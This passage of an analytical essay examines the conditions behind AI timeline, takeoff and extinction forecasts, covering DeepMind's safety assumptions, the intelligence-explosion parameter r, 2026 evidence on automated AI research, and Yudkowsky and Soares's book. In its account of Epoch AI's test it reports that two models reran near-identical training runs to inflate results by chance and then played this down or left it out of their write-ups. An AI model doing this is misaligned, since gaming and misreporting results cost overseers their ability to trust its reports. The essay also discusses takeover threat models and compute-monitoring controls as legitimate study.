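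Redwood Research also notes that an official forecast doesn't show what most employees believe. Anthropic's date would be a doctrine only if employees suffered for doubting it, and no evidence of that has emerged.

### Google DeepMind's four assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AGI. The company's safety researchers begin with four assumptions about how AI will develop and explain how each one changes their plan. They avoided committing to a date for AGI.

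| Subject | Assumption | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | Nothing fundamental in current methods will stop AI at human level | Human overseers need help from AI |
| Timelines | Very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Prefer safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods |
| Acceleration | Automated research may speed up further research | AI may have to do more of the safety work |
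| Continuity | Abilities won't jump suddenly if inputs such as computing power rise gradually | Test the approach as AI improves, and leave much more powerful systems for later |

They give different kinds of reasons for the assumptions. For the first, they cite AlphaFold, an AI system that already predicts protein structures far better than any human can. They base the case for acceleration on models of economic growth, and the case for continuity partly on the record so far, in which AI has not made sudden jumps. Growth models can show that a feedback loop is possible, but not that one will occur in AI research.

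The timeline is a planning assumption, not a prediction, but it can still lead researchers to neglect slower approaches. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these might give more general theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. If powerful AI does not arrive until 2050, there would have been time to develop them, and researchers who had concentrated on quick measures might regret it.

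This wording is also very hard to prove wrong. If powerful AI has not arrived by 2030, its arrival by then may still have been plausible in 2025. That is acceptable in a planning assumption, as long as someone eventually reconsiders the date. Otherwise "plausible within five years" could be renewed indefinitely, as the Ten Year Rule was despite its annual reviews.

Continuity is easier to test, but people could easily misremember it. Shah and colleagues measure continuity against inputs rather than time, so if automated research increased those inputs a hundredfold in a month, AI could improve enormously in that month without contradicting their assumption. Somebody who remembered only that "progress will be continuous" might expect to have years to test each safety measure.

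The researchers also limit the plan to AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work. A manager who later called it the company's plan for safe AI, without mentioning that limit, would be claiming much more than the researchers did.

### What stating assumptions can do

Publishing assumptions makes errors easier to find. Cotra's readers could change one number and see how the date changed, and Kokotajlo and Davidson both used her approach to argue for earlier dates. Nobody could test Anthropic's sentence this way, because it gives a date without the reasoning behind it.

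But publishing a correction doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In 2021 Yudkowsky published a long critique of Cotra's method, which he believes had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. He also complains that caveats can make an organisation look more careful than it is. He compares this to a respectable expert announcing a 10% chance that a ship will sink within a week, just as passengers on the sinking ship are about to head for the lifeboats. The expert has mentioned the danger, but the passengers may now be less likely to leave. Shlegeris replied that the comparison was unfair, because Open Philanthropy was one of the main organisations preparing for AI to arrive early. They disagree about how the organisation acted on that possibility, which readers can't learn from its published caveats.

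Google DeepMind's format has the advantage of connecting each assumption to a decision. If AI's abilities jumped without a matching increase in inputs, a team member could point to the part of the plan that no longer worked. A reader given only a probability, such as "18% by 2036", can't tell what the organisation would do differently at 5% or 50%.

None of the three organisations seems to have named an event that would make it reconsider its timeline assumptions. Karnofsky's exercises prepared Open Philanthropy for timelines of ten, five and three years, but nobody in the dispute mentions a result that would have led it to choose one of them. Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and expect it to change with new evidence, but their summary sets no date for a review. They describe thresholds at which a model's dangerous abilities would require new safeguards under the existing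 plan, but reaching one would not trigger a review of the plan's assumptions.

Triggers for revision wouldn't have been hard to write. Cotra could have said that her dates needed revising if algorithms improved by more than 100% a year for two years running. Later data suggest that this trigger would have been met well before her median began to look too late. Google DeepMind could state how large a jump in its test results would count against continuity. Anthropic's forecast at least has an end date, but Greenblatt proposed the July 2027 test, and the company has no obligation to accept it.

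## AI takeoff and extinction forecasts and their conditions

Every takeoff forecast is conditional on AI reaching some level of ability, so people who doubt that it ever will can still accept the forecast. The most disputed forecasts suppose that AI takes over the work of improving AI. Better AI could then do more research, but further improvements may be harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

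### When software progress speeds itself up

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, express this condition as a number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever put into AI software doubles. Software efficiency means roughly how much useful work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

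Suppose a company has fully automated its research and has a fixed stock of chips, so the number of AI researchers it can run is proportional to software efficiency. The first doubling of total research effort takes six months. With r = 1.2, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but 2.3 times as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 0.87 times as long (2/2.3). With r = 0.7, the number of researchers rises by a factor of only 1.62, and the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long.

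| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of total effort | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 7.4 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 39 months |
| Time for all ten | About 3 years | About 15 years |
| Gain in software efficiency | 4,096 times | 128 times |

The acceleration can't continue forever, and Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. Even if r is low, a company that replaces 1,000 human researchers with the equivalent of 100,000 will probably progress much faster at first, though it may then slow down.

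The example also assumes that the company needs only researchers, but researchers have to run experiments, which use computing power. Suppose that, with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of researchers raises useful research effort by a factor of only √2. Then r = 1.2 has the same effect as 0.6 did before, and each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. If every extra researcher needed extra chips, adding researchers without adding chips wouldn't help at all.

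The evidence on r is thin. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted data of this kind for scarce computing power and other factors, and estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The values of r in both columns of the table fall within that range.

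Davidson and colleagues think it about 50% likely that software alone could sustain accelerating progress. They raise this to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if AI and robots build the chips too. They call their work a rough research note. Their estimates set aside regulation and anything else people might do to slow AI down, so they say the overall likelihood is lower. But the list of conclusions at the end gives the percentages without that condition.

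Researchers haven't settled whether computing power would limit AI progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two models to data from four leading AI companies. Researchers could substitute for computing power in the first model but not in the second, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI systems. Even this paper, which is about a condition for an intelligence explosion, describes AI 2027 as projecting superintelligence in 2027 without mentioning that the forecast's authors were uncertain.

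*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data are weak, the models are misspecified, and targeted experiments are the best way to make progress. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data.

### The debate since 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on a shared blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI would probably someday improve itself far beyond everything else in weeks or hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions. If that number had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. He argued that only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would keep a self-improving AI from either stalling or improving explosively.

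In the table, r = 1.2 meets the condition for acceleration but still takes about three years to produce ten doublings, which suggests that there is more room in between than he thought. This assumes that the first doubling takes six months. If it took six days, all ten would take about five weeks.

Hanson forecast that if the next change in economic growth resembled the arrival of farming and of industry, the world economy's doubling time would fall from about 15 years to between a week and a month. He expected many firms to share this growth by trading with and copying one another. Calling Hanson and Yudkowsky the "slow" and "fast" sides therefore obscures that they disagreed less about speed than about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

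In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero, starting with only the rules of Go, learned in a few days to play better than any human. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI could make very fast gains even without redesigning itself, and so dropped self-redesign as a condition. Dropping a condition in response to new evidence can be reasonable, but Hanson objected that success at one game is weak evidence about general ability.

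Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anybody builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that already has large effects. This assumes that many people are trying to build such an AI and that no single missing ingredient would turn an AI with little effect into one that can transform the economy.

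The usual name for this view, "slow takeoff", is misleading, because someone who hears only "slow" could easily conclude that AI won't matter for a long time. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. Christiano pointed out that, on his view, AI would have a *larger* effect before superintelligence than it would on Yudkowsky's.

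In 2021 Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. However, an AI can improve quickly at mathematics without improving itself.

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy turned the argument into a model that people could adjust. He estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with about a 25% chance of less than one year. The model assumed that existing methods could produce such AI given enough computing power. Astral Codex Ten later described the report as an updated version of Cotra's timeline, which is fair but leaves out Davidson's main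 subject, the length of the takeoff.

By 2025 the discussion had narrowed to software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, considers what would happen if AI automated AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They name two main obstacles: the chips limit how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They think there are plausible ways around both, because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training in the past. The report's summary still states the forecast conditionally, with an "if" and a "could".

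The people who build these models sometimes adjust their results. Eli Lifland set his median for AGI a year and a half earlier than the AI Futures Model did. He explained in a post by the AI Futures Project that he thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out AI's effects on chip research and on the wider economy. But his median for automated coding, an earlier milestone, was a year and a half later than the model's. His AGI date alone doesn't show that he expected a later start and a faster takeoff than the model did.

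### What the evidence of 2026 says about the conditions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led several forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. METR attributed the doubling in Anthropic's pace mostly to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. But METR also warned that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

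Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news story, preserves many of METR's other caveats:

- The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
- The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.
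- Staff estimates that AI made them up to 12 times faster were very weak evidence.

METR also reported seeing no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR added that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. The Indian Express introduced the finding as "No bottlenecks". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) says in its opening summary that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way". He also mentions that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and that progress might still run into some. Reporting no evidence of bottlenecks, without confidence in that conclusion, is much weaker than claiming that none exist, and a software explosion may depend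 on their absence more than on any other condition.

The doubling doesn't show that r is greater than 1. In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency equals r times the growth rate of total research effort. If AI's help doubles the growth rate of effort, the growth rate of efficiency doubles too, whether r is 0.7 or 1.2. Estimating r requires measuring how much research effort has grown, which is difficult when much of the effort comes from AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation now records 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 agents did less than people. Nobody knows how many of those agent-workdays equal one day of a good researcher's time.

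AI also hasn't fully automated research, the condition that all these forecasts start from. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave two leading models 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's didn't help at all.

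Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their results look better, then played this down or left it out of their write-ups. Two newer models didn't fully match the human paper's results either, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. So they seem to have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. Epoch tested only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

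AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an earlier test with a similar result. The researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of resources. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and when reviewers criticised their work, they mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. The original authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

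These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because people at Anthropic still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but thought the pace could by default increase further.

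METR studied one company, and OpenAI explains its own progress differently. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Progress on that measure accelerated steeply in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. The newspaper also quotes Pachocki as writing that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". Its headline says OpenAI warns of major breakthroughs "by 2027", which presents the earliest date as a deadline.

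Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published the same measure for Anthropic's models but argued that it misses much of their improvement. Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of ability. Most of the difference comes from later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts.

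Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This suggests that better software can improve AI substantially without much larger training runs. It is little evidence of how much computing power experiments need, because a company may use far more on the experiments that work out how to train a model than on the final training run.

Algorithms that help only in large training runs would further complicate the forecast. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Part of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore result from growing computing power, and would stop if computing power stopped growing. Davidson thinks the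 effect is small, based on a guess about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. He has worked on this forecast since at least 2023 and is still looking for conditions that might make it fail.

Within a day, a post on the forum LessWrong misstated which models Kaplan's figure covered. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that Anthropic's *frontier* models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and worried that this undermined proposals to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user replied within hours that the claim covered most of the models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, so the most powerful ones could have used more. The correction was quick because the original wording was public and someone checked it.

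### The book's title and its text

Forecasts that AI will cause human extinction add a further step, from superintelligence to everyone's death. The best known is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published in September 2025. "It" is superintelligence. The prediction is explicitly conditional and includes no forecast of whether or when anyone will build superintelligence.

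In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the title's claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They add that they "do not mean that as hyperbole". The title omits these conditions, but the full sentence expresses no more doubt than the title does.

Without the missing condition, the title implies that nobody can ever build superintelligence safely, but the text allows that a much better understanding might change the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares take that possibility seriously, since they want governments to halt development and suggest enhancing human intelligence so that better researchers could eventually solve the problem.

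Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, has compared their message with a more qualified version he attributes to Mowshowitz, and has also given his own view.

| Version | Condition, besides building superintelligence | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title | None | No doubt expressed | Everyone dies |
| The book's text | Techniques and understanding remotely like today's | No doubt expressed | Everyone dies |
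| Mowshowitz, according to Muehlhauser | "Anything like current conditions" | "Probably" | Everyone dies |
| Muehlhauser's own reasoning since 2010 | Anything close to current conditions | "Probably" | Everyone dies or loses most of their power |

"Current conditions" could include competition between companies or weak regulation, as well as techniques. If so, a treaty might make the "if" clause false even without scientific progress. Muehlhauser adds that he is more agnostic when he gives weight to what other people think, and that his overall estimate hasn't consistently been as high as "probably".

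Some invented numbers show how much the qualifications can change. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that superintelligence will be built this century, and a 60% chance that, if so, it will be under conditions like today's. They think everyone would then die with 80% probability, and with 20% probability under better conditions. The overall chance of extinction from superintelligence is:

0.7 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.39

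This person could largely agree with Mowshowitz's version and still think that humanity will probably survive.

The book's claim may also depend on the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but that nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence. If takeoff lasts ten years, people will be able to study many systems nearly as capable as a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from an AI too weak to take over may not apply to one strong enough to do so. They may be right, but their answer is more plausible if the gap between the two systems is large, and the book's title does not indicate that the claim might depend on this.

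### Is the slogan justified?

A title has to be short, and nobody expects it to contain every condition. Yudkowsky defends bluntness more broadly. He thinks people choose milder statements than his, such as that the danger is hard to predict but worryingly high, largely because of what they can say "in polite company". If he is right, hedges may reflect a speaker's social position more than the evidence.

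Muehlhauser disagrees with this diagnosis. He thinks he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technologies in poorly understood circumstances. Yet he wants people who believe the blunt version to argue for it loudly and repeatedly, because he sees a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. He also says that most concrete progress so far, such as export controls on chips, has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years.

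The objection is that people who repeat the book's title, unlike those who say "smoking kills", may not know its qualifications. Few people who have seen the book on a shelf could say which techniques the claim covers. A supporter who knows only the title may dismiss safety research as pointless. If somebody builds a superintelligence by very different methods and people survive, the title will be wrong, but the qualified claim in the text won't be. Judging by the published evidence, nobody has asked the book's supporters what they think the claim depends on.

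### Deferring to a founder

Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to found the field of AI safety, so people may accept his forecasts because they are his. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of other established researchers. He was responding partly to a post in which Yudkowsky treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. The post had a large effect on readers even though it contained no substantial new arguments. Garfinkel took this as a sign that they were deferring to Yudkowsky.

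Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had thought that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel also thought that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of a fast takeoff, because the arguments for it had significant gaps. When others later published arguments for a slow takeoff, a number of researchers moved towards that view.

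In one reply, an alignment researcher called Garfinkel's conclusion transparently false. The researcher argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often avoided making large claims. The researcher also argued that deference is mostly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the effective altruism movement had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. But the researcher accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that people should allow for this.

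Garfinkel answered that being original is different from being well calibrated, and that a person can be early to an idea partly because they are too confident. He also thought that the movement had already decided to take the risk seriously, so the important question was whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. That seems right for a funder choosing between causes, but the researcher's point is probably more useful to a newcomer deciding what to read.

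The researcher also distinguished between what people conclude from their own reasoning and what they believe after considering everyone else's opinions. Those who defer only to people reporting the second kind of belief may be deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Greenberg found something similar in medical papers that cited reviews instead of data. Muehlhauser avoids the problem by stating both beliefs and labelling each. Anyone who repeated only his "probably" would be presenting a conclusion from his own reasoning as what he believes after considering other people's opinions.

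Garfinkel later criticised his own method. He had used the first examples that came to mind, and had called them cherry-picked without explaining how he chose them. He said he should have either defended his main claim more fully or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also thought he might remove one example after commenters offered a more favourable reading. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

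This exchange took place on the effective altruism movement's main public forum, where Yudkowsky, one of the movement's best-known thinkers, had many admirers. Garfinkel's critics objected to his reasoning, and one worried that the post would simply lower Yudkowsky's standing, but the discussion shows no formal penalty for doubting Yudkowsky. Readers can't tell from it whether less established people had similar doubts and kept quiet.
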